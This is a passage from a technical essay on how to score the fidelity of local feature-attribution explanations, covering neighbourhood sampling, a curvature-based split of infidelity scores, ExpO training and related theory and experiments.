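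Adversarial neighbours also leave many scores untested. For the lender without the debt threshold, a step down the gradient always lowers income by 2 for every 3 it adds to debt, and never changes the address. The attribution (2, −3, 9) predicts all such neighbours perfectly, although its address score is invented. The attribution (6.5, 0, 0), which gives debt a score of 0, also predicts them perfectly. If income falls by 0.2 and debt rises by 0.3, the credit score falls by 1.3, and this attribution predicts a fall of 6.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. On the original eight neighbours, however, its mean squared error is 29.25, more than twice that of the empty explanation.

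Real adversarial neighbours don't all lie in one direction, because the gradient of a curved model changes direction as the input moves and the three random pixels add some variety. They are still better for finding places where an explanation fails than for scoring the explanation. Xu-Darme and colleagues use them alongside uniform sampling, as a sanity check on the metrics.

### Real data points as neighbours

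The neighbours described so far are all artificial. Gaussian noise can give a yes-or-no feature a value between yes and no, and it moves income and debt independently even if they rise together in the data. An evaluator can avoid both problems by testing on real inputs.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, build such a neighbourhood for Shapley values. They keep a fixed sample of reference points from the data and give each a weight that falls with its distance from x. The same weights would work for a CLE score:

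$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,\text{loss}(\text{exp}_x(x_i),\,g(x_i))}{\sum_i w_i(x)}.$$

The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from x. The evaluator can try any bandwidth after running the model once on each data point, whereas Gaussian noise requires new model outputs for every new σ. But Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that a narrow bandwidth makes the estimate unstable where data are sparse, because only a few points have any weight. They suggest adapting the bandwidth to the data, for instance so that the nearest 25% of points get no more than 75% of the weight. That seems too wide for testing slopes near x, since at least a quarter of the weight would go to the farthest 75% of points.

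Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, use real neighbours from the test set. To compute what they call generalized infidelity, they take the explanations made at test points near each input x, use each one to predict the model's output at x, and average the absolute errors. They also report each explanation's error at its own input, which they call "infidelity". This is the pre-2018 test at x, not the measure of the same name by Yeh and colleagues.

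The two measures can rank methods differently. On film reviews, MeLIME, a variant of LIME that samples realistic neighbours, had an error of 0.029 at x, against 0.053 for LINEX, Dhurandhar and colleagues' method. With explanations from neighbouring reviews, the order reversed, with errors of 0.391 for MeLIME and 0.361 for LINEX. Both errors were several times larger than at x, partly because two neighbouring reviews may differ in many words.

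Using real neighbours also requires features that mean the same thing in both inputs. Dhurandhar and colleagues could not compute generalized infidelity for the randomly perturbed versions of their image explanations, because those explanations score superpixels (patches of similar pixels), which differ between photographs.

### Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

Generalized infidelity reverses the roles of x and x'. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, define the general form of this reversal, mainly because it lets them prove bounds on how well models and explanations generalise. With squared loss, D for the distribution of real data and N_x for the neighbourhood, the mirrored score is

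$$\text{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(\text{exp}_{x'}(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

Li and colleagues call the input used to generate an explanation the source point and the input used to test it the target point. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity takes a real source point and averages over artificial targets around it. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity reverses these roles, averaging over artificial sources for a real target, so it always compares the explanation with the model at a realistic input.

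Their reason for preferring realistic targets is that models often behave erratically away from their training data. They give a model with two features,

g(x) = x₁ − βx₁x₂²,

and data in which x₂ is always 0. On every real input the output is simply x₁, so one would want a slope of 1 for x₁. If the neighbours have a standard deviation of 1 in both features, however, the linear explanation with the lowest ordinary error gives x₁ a slope of 1 − β. For β = 10 this is −9, which has the wrong sign. The mirrored score uses only targets with x₂ = 0 and favours the slope of 1.

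The neighbourhood in this example is as wide as the data. If we repeat the calculation with noise of standard deviation σ around a real input, the slope is 1 − βσ². For β = 10 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.9, which most users would probably accept. A narrow neighbourhood therefore removes most of the problem, unless the model changes extremely fast just off the data.

Mirroring has a drawback too, which Li and colleagues show with a third feature, x₃, that always equals x₁ in the data. The explanations x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ then agree at every real input, so they get the same mirrored score, even though the model never uses x₃. An ordinary neighbourhood varies x₃ separately from x₁, which exposes the error. The same choice between fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data separates the two kinds of Shapley value. Li and colleagues accept that their measure isn't meant to find what the model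 uses for its decisions. Ordinary sampling is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to find that.

Another limitation is that the mirrored score at x tests the explanations made for neighbours of x, rather than the one the user received at x. An evaluator can regroup the average by source point, but then needs real data near each source. For a patient with a rare disease, the nearest data may come from people whose cases are quite different. The mirrored score also needs 50 explanations for 50 neighbours, whereas the ordinary score needs one explanation and 50 model outputs. The difference is large for a method like LIME, which queries the model many times for every explanation.

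### How far deletion tests go

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran a deletion test that blacked out pixels in order from highest score to lowest, stopping at half the pixels. The resulting images were on average about 30,000 to 43,000 from the originals, depending on the explanation method, which is 100 to 140 times as far as the uniform neighbours. Related tests multiply the image by its saliency map to hide the unimportant parts, and the average distance in these tests was between 27,000 and 52,000.

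These distances are best read as orders of magnitude. The paper gives a distance of 752,614 for one masked image, but two valid images of this size can be at most about 113,000 apart, the distance from all black to all white.

Tests at such distances can't measure whether an attribution predicts the effects of small changes. They also use inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls after half of a photograph turns black, the model may have relied on the missing pixels, or it may be reacting to the black shapes. Xu-Darme and colleagues prefer close neighbours for this reason, and they are right to do so for scores that users read as slopes. But a user who wants to know whether the classifier would still recognise a dog if its head were removed from the image needs a test with changes larger than one grey level.

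Sampling close to x seems to make inputs more realistic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish real data from the mixed inputs that Shapley calculations create by combining features of x with features of other data points. The classifiers did significantly worse when those other points came from near x. But inputs close to x can still fall outside the data distribution, and a model can behave strangely there, as in the example with βx₁x₂².

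### Sampling error

An evaluator who draws neighbours at random gets a different score each time. If the model is linear within the neighbourhood and the noise is Gaussian, the anchored surrogate's error at a neighbour is Gaussian with mean zero, and the squared error has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. With n neighbours, the standard error of the score is therefore √(2/n) times the score, which is 63% for five neighbours, 20% for 50 and 5.6% for 640.

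Five neighbours per input, as in the MAPLE experiments, are too few to grade one explanation but enough to compare methods over a whole test set. The Housing data, for example, has about 126 test inputs, which gives about 630 neighbours in each trial.

Jumps in the model's output make sampling less reliable. For example, the lender deducts 20 points once debt exceeds 8.5, and the applicant's debt is 8. If debt varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.215, about 1% of neighbours cross the threshold. The attribution (2, −3, 0) has a squared error of 400 for each of those neighbours and 0 for the rest, so its true score is 4. A sample of 50 neighbours has a 60% chance of containing none that cross the threshold, which gives a score of 0. A sample with exactly one gives a score of 8.

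In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) measured the sampling error of infidelity for a classifier of skin-lesion images. They generated 640 perturbations, repeatedly drew subsets of 20 to 640 from them, and recomputed the score for each subset. The score ranges for different explanation methods overlapped strongly, and they concluded that a reliable evaluation needs 640 perturbations. They added that their procedure understates the error because large subsets of the same 640 perturbations share most of their members.

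Directed Prediction Change is an alternative that uses no random sampling. It replaces features with their average in the data, one group at a time, first from the highest score to the lowest and then in the opposite order. Existing tests of this kind treat a fall in the output as a sign that the feature mattered, which doesn't work when the attributions are slopes. For example, if the average income is 50 and the applicant earns 30, putting in the average raises the credit score by 40, as a slope of +2 predicts. Directed Prediction Change therefore multiplies each change in output by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the change in the input. With 20 steps in each order, it needs 40 model outputs, and its median running time was about a tenth of infidelity's.

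The metric is fast because it measures something else. It replaces features with averages, which moves the input far from x, and Iselborn and colleagues name local perturbations as future work. It also uses only the order and signs of the scores, so (2, −3, 0) and (20, −30, 0) get the same result. Excluding LIME, its rank correlation with local infidelity ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across four models. A negative correlation means the two metrics agree, because high values are good on one and low values are good on the other. For different settings of LIME, the correlation ranged from −0.83 to +0.70. The positive value came from one neural network, where the metrics tended to rank the settings in opposite order. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to infidelity's values, which hardly varied there. They may be right, but their comparison has no independent standard that could show which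 metric was wrong.

An evaluator can also reduce the noise without leaving the neighbourhood. The model's outputs don't depend on the explanation, so one set of neighbours can serve for every method. For two attributions s and t, the difference between their squared errors at one neighbour is

(s·d − Δ)² − (t·d − Δ)² = (s·d)² − (t·d)² − 2Δ(s − t)·d.

The Δ² term, often the largest source of variation when the model's output jumps, has cancelled. Averaging these differences can show that one attribution is better even when the separate ranges of the two scores overlap.

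## How the model's own behaviour enters the score

With enough neighbours, the sampling error disappears, but the score still combines the attribution's error with the error any linear surrogate would have because of the model's curvature. For a smooth model and Gaussian neighbours, a short derivation separates the two errors exactly.

### Splitting the score

Suppose that the model's output changes near x as

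$$\Delta=\nabla g\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd.$$

Here ∇g is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. The formula is exact for a quadratic model, and for other smooth models it is an approximation that improves as d shrinks.

The anchored surrogate predicts a change of s·d, so its error is

$$s\cdot d-\Delta=(s-\nabla g)\cdot d-\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd.$$

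Let every feature move independently by Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². To get the expected squared error, we square this expression and average. The square of the linear part averages to σ²‖∇g − s‖². The cross product of the linear and the curved part multiplies three displacements together, so it changes sign when d becomes −d and averages to zero. For the curved part we need the average of (dᵀHd)². The quantity dᵀHd has mean σ² tr(H) and variance 2σ⁴ tr(H²), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The average of a square is the variance plus the squared mean, which gives

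$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s\cdot d-\Delta)^2\big]=\sigma^2\|\nabla g-s\|^2+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}\Big[2\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2)+(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2\Big].$$

The σ² term is the explanation's error, and it is zero only if s equals the gradient. The σ⁴ term depends only on the model and the width of the neighbourhood, so no attribution can score below it.

A third lender's model has the same slopes for our applicant but subtracts a further ½(debt − 8)², so each extra thousand of debt lowers its output by more than the last. The gradient at a debt of 8 is still (2, −3, 0). The only nonzero entry of H is −1, for debt, and the floor is ¾σ⁴.

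| σ | (2, −3, 0), exact gradient | (2, −2.7, 0), debt score 10% too small | (0, 0, 0), empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000075 | 0.000975 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 13.75 |
| 3 | 60.75 | 61.56 | 177.75 |

In the narrow neighbourhood, the slightly wrong attribution scores 13 times as high as the exact one. In the wide neighbourhood, it differs by only 1.3%, which an evaluator would hardly notice. The explanation's error grows with the square of σ, and the floor grows with its fourth power. For a quadratic model, moving from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.25, the two settings of the 2018 experiments, multiplies the explanation's error by 6.25 and the floor by 39. A score that rises with σ is therefore not evidence of a worse explanation, since the explanation may not have changed.

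Gaussian neighbourhoods are still in use. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, estimates infidelity from 50 Gaussian perturbations per image with σ = 0.02.

### Steepness alone costs nothing

The gradient appears in the formula only through its distance from s. If the model is linear, H is zero, and an attribution equal to the gradient scores zero however steep the model is. Plumb and colleagues note in the longer version of their 2019 paper that a linear model with large coefficients has a large Lipschitz constant (its greatest rate of change) but can still have almost perfect neighbourhood fidelity. They argue that how well a model can be explained locally depends on how much the part left unexplained varies.

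This narrows the objection by Xu-Darme and colleagues that CLE ignores the model's instability near the input. A model can be unstable because it is steep or curved, and only curvature causes error when the gradient is exact.

In the shorter workshop version of the 2019 paper, Plumb and colleagues make the related claim that the expected squared error of the best local linear explanation is at most the variance of the model's output in the neighbourhood. A constant function equal to the average output has an error equal to the variance, and the best linear function can't do worse than a constant. This argument requires a free intercept. An anchored surrogate has to equal g(x) at x, so the best one is only guaranteed to do no worse than the empty explanation, whose error E[Δ²] is the variance plus the square of the average output change.

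For the quadratic model we can compute how loose the variance bound is. The variance is

$$\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2+\tfrac12\sigma^4\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2),$$

while the best linear function with a free intercept has an error of ½σ⁴ tr(H²). The gap between them is σ²‖∇g‖², which is all steepness. A steep linear model has a large variance and a best error of zero, so for such a model the bound is useless. It is tight for a model that is nearly flat at x, but there a low score means little, because the empty explanation gets one too.

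### Steepness magnifies existing errors

Few attributions are exact, and a 10% error in an attribution is larger in absolute terms when the slope is larger. For example, if a model has one feature and d is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], the average size of d is 0.05. If the slope is 10 and the attribution gives 9, the mean absolute error is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. If the slope is 0.1 and the attribution is empty, the error is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The attribution that is 90% right therefore scores ten times worse than the empty one, or a hundred times worse with squared loss.

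This can reverse the ranking of two explanation methods. Suppose the test set has nine inputs where the slope is 0.1 and one where it is 10. Method A is exact on the nine and 20% off on the tenth. Method B returns zero on the nine and is 10% off on the tenth.

| Mean absolute error | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine inputs with slope 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| The input with slope 10 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
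| Average over all ten | 0.0100 | 0.0095 |

Method B scores better than Method A, although nine of B's ten explanations are empty. The model is linear around all ten inputs, so curvature does not affect the result. With absolute loss the result is close, and B wins only if the steep slope is more than 90 times the shallow one. Squared loss gives the steep input even more weight. B's average loss is then 0.00036 and A's is 0.00133, and B wins if the steep slope is more than about 17 times the shallow one.

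Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the average is for. Someone who wants to predict the model's outputs with the least total error should choose B, since almost all the output changes happen at the steep input. But a regulator who wants every applicant to get a true explanation should choose A. Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a correction, LRC, that divides each error by the size of the output change, which brings the average closer to measuring what the regulator wants.

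### What makes the floor high

The floor contains both tr(H²), which grows with curvature of either sign, and tr(H), in which upward and downward curvature cancel. With two features, the floor is 2σ⁴h² for a bowl that curves upwards by h along both, and σ⁴h² for a saddle that curves upwards by h along one and downwards by h along the other. The bowl is worse for an anchored surrogate because the output tends to lie above the surrogate on every side, so the errors don't average to zero.

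A free intercept removes that average, and so removes the (tr H)² part of the floor. If all p features have the same curvature, this part is p/(p + 2) of the floor, which is a third with one feature and 98% with 103. With many features, an explanation with a free intercept could therefore avoid nearly all of the floor, while an anchored gradient's score must include all of it.

Yeh and colleagues bound the gradient's infidelity in terms of curvature. If the norm of the Hessian is nowhere larger than L, they show, the gradient's infidelity is at most

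$$\frac{L^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4,$$

and they conclude that the gradient is a completely faithful explanation of a model with no curvature. That agrees with the decomposition, but as an estimate of the floor the bound can be very poor. With Gaussian perturbations and curvature L along every feature, it is twice the actual floor. If there are 103 features and the model curves along only one of them, the floor is ¾σ⁴L² and the bound is about 7,200 times too high.

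The same curvature term appears in recent work on the internals of neural networks. To find out what a component does, researchers can replace its activation with the value it takes on another input and see how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of the estimate into a dominant term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation, and a smaller remainder. It uses this split to flag unreliable estimates. Because the explanation in attribution patching is always the gradient, the error comes entirely from the model's nonlinearity. The calculation also needs less compute than a CLE score, because it concerns one known displacement rather than an average over a neighbourhood.

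### Kinks and jumps

Many networks aren't smooth. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and the formula above would put the floor at zero even though the network bends at every boundary between regions. The workshop paper gives a toy example in which Bob's loan application fails and the model is hard to explain to him because it has many kinks and abrupt changes.

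The split survives in a more general form. Write Σ for E[dd^⊤] and s* for the least-squares attribution, which minimises infidelity. Then, for any model and any neighbourhood in which Σ is invertible and the averages exist,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s\cdot d-\Delta)^2\big]=(s-s^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(s-s^*)+\mathbb{E}\big[(s^*\!\cdot d-\Delta)^2\big].$$

There is no cross term because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the displacements used in the fit. The floor is now the score of the best attribution, regardless of why no linear function does better.

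We can check this on the lender who deducts 20 points once debt exceeds 8.5. For the eight neighbours, Σ is the identity matrix, so the part of the score that depends on the explanation is the squared distance between s and s*. The best attribution is (2, −13, 0), with an error of 100.

| Scores for income, debt, address | Lender without the threshold | Lender with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −3, 0), exact gradient | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
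| (0, 0, 0), empty | 13 | 173 + 100 = 273 |
| (2, 0, 3), plausible but wrong | 18 | 178 + 100 = 278 |

The floor accounts for half of the gradient's error of 200. The other half arises because the threshold moves the best attribution from (2, −3, 0) to (2, −13, 0). So the model's behaviour affects the score here by raising the floor and by changing which attribution gets the lowest error. In the quadratic case with Gaussian neighbours, it only raises the floor.

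If the neighbours are Gaussian and the model has kinks but no jumps, integration by parts shows that s* is the model's gradient averaged over the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at noisy copies of the input, estimates this quantity if its noise has the same σ. Apart from sampling error, it then scores at least as well as any other anchored attribution at every input.

### One kink, two losses

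The choice of loss also determines how a kink affects the ranking. For example, the function g(x) = max(0, 10x) is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 10. The explained input is x = −0.02, and d is again uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The gradient at x is 0, but 40% of the neighbours lie beyond the kink, where the output is positive.

The least-squares slope is E[dΔ]/E[d²] = 0.01173/0.00333, or 3.52.

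| Attribution | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, exact gradient | 0.085 | 0.160 |
| 3.52, least-squares slope | 0.044 | 0.171 |

The neighbours farthest to the right, where the gradient's error reaches 0.8, contribute most of the squared loss, and a positive slope reduces their errors. Under absolute loss, raising the slope slightly from zero changes each neighbour's error in proportion to its distance from x. The error shrinks for neighbours beyond the kink, which account for 48% of the total distance, and grows for the rest, which account for 52%, so zero is narrowly the best slope.

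The gradient doesn't always score best under absolute loss. For example, x³ has a gradient of 0 at x = 0, but it rises to the right and falls to the left, so a small positive slope gives lower absolute and squared error than the gradient does.

Plumb and colleagues would probably not consider 3.52 a worse explanation than 0. They argue against explanations built from the gradient at x because these cannot be adjusted to the size of the neighbourhood. Their example is a wavy curve whose gradients at 0.4 and 0.5 differ radically, although a single line describes the trend from 0 to 1 fairly well. On this view, 3.52 reasonably summarises the model's response to changes of up to 0.1. However, a user who inferred from it that a rise of 0.01 would raise the output by 0.035 would be wrong, because such a rise leaves the output unchanged.

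The best slope depends on the radius the evaluator chooses. For neighbours within 0.01 of x it is 0, because none of them crosses the kink. It is 2.16 within 0.05 and 4.85 within 1. If x lies exactly on the kink, every neighbourhood includes both sides of it. The best slope is then 5, and its squared error is half that of the empty explanation, however small the radius.

### Which comparisons are safe

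Every anchored attribution has the same floor under squared loss when the input and neighbours are the same. The floor cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from another, so it can't change their order. An evaluator who only wants to know which of several saliency maps best predicts the model near one photograph doesn't need to correct for it. Xu-Darme and colleagues use absolute error, for which the score doesn't split in this way, so their ranking at one input could depend on curvature in a more complicated way.

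The floor also cancels from the difference between two methods' averages when both explain the same inputs to the same model, since both averages contain the same average floor. It raises both averages and makes their relative difference look smaller, but under squared loss it doesn't change their order. The order of methods A and B reversed because of the weight that steep inputs receive.

Comparisons across inputs or models have no such protection. In the table of the two lenders, the exact gradient scores 200 for the lender with the threshold, while the loan officer's false explanation scores 18 for the other lender. A cut-off of, say, 50 would therefore reject the exact gradient and accept the false explanation.

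Yeh and colleagues optimised an attribution for blanked-out square patches, and its score gives an estimate of how large the floor is in practice. They averaged the scores over 50 images per dataset.

| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Optimised attribution, estimating the floor | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
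| Floor as a share of the gradient's score | 19% | 14% | 16% |

The gradient's score is 64 times higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but the floor is also 57 times higher, so the difference in scores does not show that gradients explain the ImageNet model 64 times better. Part of the difference may come from patch size, which differed between the datasets. The ImageNet floor may also be somewhat too high, because Yeh and colleagues treated each block of 2 × 2 pixels as one feature on that dataset.

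On all three datasets, another attribution would have avoided more than four fifths of the gradient's error. This avoidable part is also a result of the model's nonlinearity, because a gradient computed without error would have scored zero on a linear model. The nonlinearity affected the score mostly by moving the best attribution away from the gradient, and much less by raising the lowest error any attribution could achieve. The patches changed the input far more than perturbations in a typical CLE neighbourhood do, so the proportions could be quite different close to x.

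The floor close to x is hard to estimate for images because they have so many features. One way to estimate it is to fit a linear function to the neighbours and measure the remaining error, but Plumb and colleagues point out that this error is zero unless there are at least as many neighbours as features. With fifty neighbours of an image that has 196,608 channel values, almost any model would look perfectly linear.

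The model's curvature outside the neighbourhood can affect LIME's score. Plumb and colleagues measured LIME's squared error on ordinary neural networks, with standardised data and neighbours at σ = 0.1. The error was 0.140 on the Housing data and 0.0012 on Day, a difference of more than a hundredfold. They attribute the low errors on Day to a very nearly linear relationship between inputs and targets.

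But their figures for LIME's error at x itself are almost the same, at 0.140 and 0.0012. On the Autompgs data, the error was 0.041 for neighbours and 0.040 at x. Nearly all of LIME's score therefore came from missing the model's output at x, and very little from wrong slopes or from curvature within the neighbourhood. We would expect this if LIME fits its line to samples from a wide region, as Laugel and colleagues found that its default settings did. If the model curves over that region, the fitted line can pass well above or below g(x). The miss at x would also explain why the score on the Housing data rose only slightly when Plumb and colleagues increased σ, since that miss doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are.

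## What happens to the score when the model is changed

If part of a CLE score comes from the model, retraining the model should change the score even when the explanation method stays the same. In a 2019 paper, Plumb and colleagues trained neural networks to be easier to explain, then ran LIME and MAPLE on them without changing either method.

### How ExpO trains a model

Their method, ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises. For each training input x, ExpO does the following:

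1. Draw m neighbours from a Gaussian distribution around x.
2. Compute the model's output at each neighbour.
3. Fit a linear function to those outputs by least squares.
4. Average the squared errors of the fit, multiply by a weight γ, and add the result to the ordinary prediction loss.

With y for the correct answer at x, the loss at one training input is

$$\mathcal{L}(g(x),y)+\gamma\,\min_{\beta}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(x'_j)-\beta\cdot x'_j\big)^2 .$$

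Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the network to reduce the penalty along with the prediction error.

ExpO refits the linear function whenever the network changes, so no explanation method's mistakes enter the penalty. If the fit has a free intercept, the penalty estimates the error of the best linear surrogate, so it discourages curvature but not steepness. For the third lender, whose model is a curved function of debt, the penalty comes to ½σ⁴ with many neighbours, whatever the slopes are.

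Plumb and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for the penalty and σ = 0.1 for the evaluation. For a quadratic model, the penalty is 625 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.1, so training would have little to reduce at 0.1. On the Housing data, the wider setting generally gave LIME its best scores, which makes sense if LIME samples from a wide region.

For d features and m neighbours, the regression needs on the order of d³ + d²m operations, plus m runs of the model. It also needs more neighbours than coefficients, or the penalty is zero. For an image with 196,608 channel values, d³ is about 8 × 10¹⁵, for every training image at every step. A faster variant, ExpO-1D-Fidelity, changes one randomly chosen feature and fits a line along that feature only, which takes on the order of m operations. On MSD, a song dataset with 90 features, this halved the time per training step. But the variant can't detect interactions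 between features. If a model multiplies income by debt, its output is linear in each one separately, so the one-dimensional penalty is zero even though the model is nonlinear.

### The same explainers on retrained networks

Plumb and colleagues mention seven UCI regression problems besides MSD but report results for six. The table shows mean squared errors on test inputs not used in training, averaged over 20 trials.

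| Dataset | LIME, normal network | LIME, ExpO network | MAPLE, normal network | MAPLE, ExpO network | Prediction error, normal | Prediction error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.0015 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Day | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0012 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
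| Music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Winequality-red | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.0028 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| MSD | 0.117 | 0.029 | not measured | not measured | 0.583 | 0.557 |

Plumb and colleagues describe the improvements as frequently over 50% and at least around 25%, though the smallest in the table are 22% and 23%, for MAPLE on Music and Communities. They also report lower prediction error on Communities, Day and MSD, and similar accuracy on the other datasets. On SUPPORT2, a hospital dataset for predicting whether patients die, LIME's error for one of the network's two outputs fell from 0.182 to 0.051 and MAPLE's from 0.035 to 0.018, while accuracy rose from 83.0% to 83.4%. The one-dimensional variant usually helped less, and it lowered accuracy on SUPPORT2 by a percentage point.

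They chose the weight γ by prediction accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much the score can change. On a breast-cancer dataset, they also tried a deliberately excessive weight. This cut LIME's error from 0.1 to 0.0035 and MAPLE's from 0.039 to 0.0014, both by a factor of about 28, but made the network less accurate.

Standard penalties that simplify a network by limiting the size of its weights (L1 and L2 regularisation) had much less effect. They left LIME's error on Housing at 0.13 and 0.12, against 0.14 without them. Plumb and colleagues conclude that such penalties barely affect how well a model can be explained. In their figures, however, LIME's error on Day fell from 0.0012 to 0.00018 and 0.00015. The target there is almost linear, so a network that fits it better is probably also easier to explain.

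The networks' accuracy and the LIME coefficients that Plumb and colleagues report for individual houses suggest that ExpO didn't simply flatten the networks. For one house, the length of the coefficient vector fell by 15%, from 0.73 to 0.63, while LIME's squared error fell from 0.099 to 0.0021. Shrinking the changes in a network's output by 15% would reduce squared errors by only about 28%. Across five such houses, the improvement ranged from none to a 75-fold reduction in error.

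Plumb and colleagues should have interpreted the LIME columns more cautiously. Nearly all of LIME's score, on both the normal and the ExpO networks, came from missing the model's output at x. On Housing, for example, LIME's error with the ExpO network is 0.057 both at x and on the neighbours. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether LIME's slopes improved. MAPLE's results on Communities are somewhat better evidence, because the error there was much larger on the neighbours than at x, and the difference fell from 0.15 to 0.11 with ExpO.

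For images, Plumb and colleagues use another penalty, the average squared change in the model's output between x and its neighbours. This is the error of the empty explanation, which predicts no change, so the penalty discourages steepness as well as curvature. On handwritten digits, a measure of how much the gradient map changes between neighbours fell from 6.94 without the penalty to 0.0008 with it, and accuracy was 99% in both cases. But the measure squares the gradient, so dividing all the network's outputs by 93 would have lowered it just as much without changing any classification.

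### Whether people noticed

The user study tested the slopes more directly. Participants had to raise a house-price model's prediction by a fixed amount. At each step they changed one feature by a fixed amount, then saw the new price and a new explanation. The interface hid the features' names, so participants couldn't rely on knowing that extra rooms raise the price. Each participant did five rounds with a normal network and an ExpO network side by side, starting from the same house.

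Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and removed six who had at least one extremely long round, probably from random clicking. The remaining 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one (p = 0.001). Of these, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 chose the normal network's, and 15 had no preference. The ExpO network's explanations better matched 26 participants' expectations of how the price would change, while 11 chose the normal network's and 17 had no preference. A simple program that chose features from the explanations alone also finished sooner with the ExpO network.

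These results make it more plausible that a lower score means a more useful explanation. But the participants compared two models, and a smoother model may be easier to steer with any explanation. Some participants who preferred the normal network liked that its larger scores made the target easier to hit. Plumb and colleagues suspect that these participants benefited from the network's unpredictable jumps, which sometimes landed in the target range.

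### Why an explainable model might generalise

ExpO's slight gains in accuracy raise the question of whether a model that is easy to explain locally should also do better on new data. Li and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two. It uses mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, the average error at real inputs of explanations made nearby. With high probability, the model's squared error on new data is at most the sum of

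- four times its squared error on the training data;
- twice the mirrored score on new data;
- four times the mirrored score on the training data;
- a complexity term, which depends on how flexible the local explanations are and how little their neighbourhoods overlap.

The proof bounds the squared difference between the model's output g and the correct answer y by comparing both with the explanation's prediction e: (g − y)² is at most 2(g − e)² + 2(e − y)². The first term is the mirrored score. The second is the error of a collection of simple functions, which is easier to bound than the error of a neural network.

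Each point in the input space may have a different function, so the collection of functions isn't automatically simple. Li and colleagues account for this with a disjointedness factor ρ, which ranges from 1 if all neighbourhoods coincide to √m if none overlap, where m is now the number of training points. In a simplified case where every neighbourhood covers the same fraction of the data, ρ is one over the square root of that fraction. With 10,000 points and neighbourhoods covering 1% of the data, ρ is 10, and its maximum is 100. For linear explanations, the complexity term shrinks roughly as ρ/√m, so if no neighbourhoods overlap, adding data doesn't shrink it.

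The bound is therefore useful only if the neighbourhoods are wide enough to overlap and the model is still nearly linear across them. On several UCI datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2 without a sharp rise in the mirrored score. They warn that practical neighbourhoods for images may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

The bound limits only the worst case, so a model that is hard to explain may still predict well. It is also too loose to explain ExpO's results, such as the fall in error on Communities from 0.49 to 0.46, because a training error of 0.1 already puts the limit at 0.4 or higher.

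A second theorem covers explainers such as MAPLE, which fit explanations to a limited set of real data points and can overfit them. It bounds the mirrored score on new data by the score on the data used for the explanations, plus a similar complexity term. The bound holds only if the model was trained on separate data. In the experiments, wider neighbourhoods mostly narrowed the gap between the two scores, as the theorem predicts. The score on the explainer's own data rose steadily with width, but on every dataset the score on new data fell over some range of widths. Very narrow neighbourhoods can make these explanations worse, because each one is fitted to too few points.

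The workshop version of the ExpO paper gives an earlier bound, under which the average error of the best linear fit on new inputs should be close to its average on the training inputs. The proof sketch uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the model is fixed before the data is drawn. The proof is incomplete because ExpO chooses the model to make the error small at those same training inputs. The measurements on test data are better evidence that the improvement carries over to new inputs.

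### Adversarial training and smoothing

More recent work changes the image classifier and keeps the explainer fixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to mislead them. A third kind of network had an added layer that blurs the internal feature maps. They computed gradients and Integrated Gradients for each kind on the same 1,000 images, which all three networks classified correctly.

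The faithfulness measure was ROAD, a deletion test in which a higher score means accuracy falls faster as the top-scored pixels are removed. ROAD is not a CLE metric and alters the input much more than CLE metrics do, but its scores also shifted when the model was changed.

| Photographs and explainer | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
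| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
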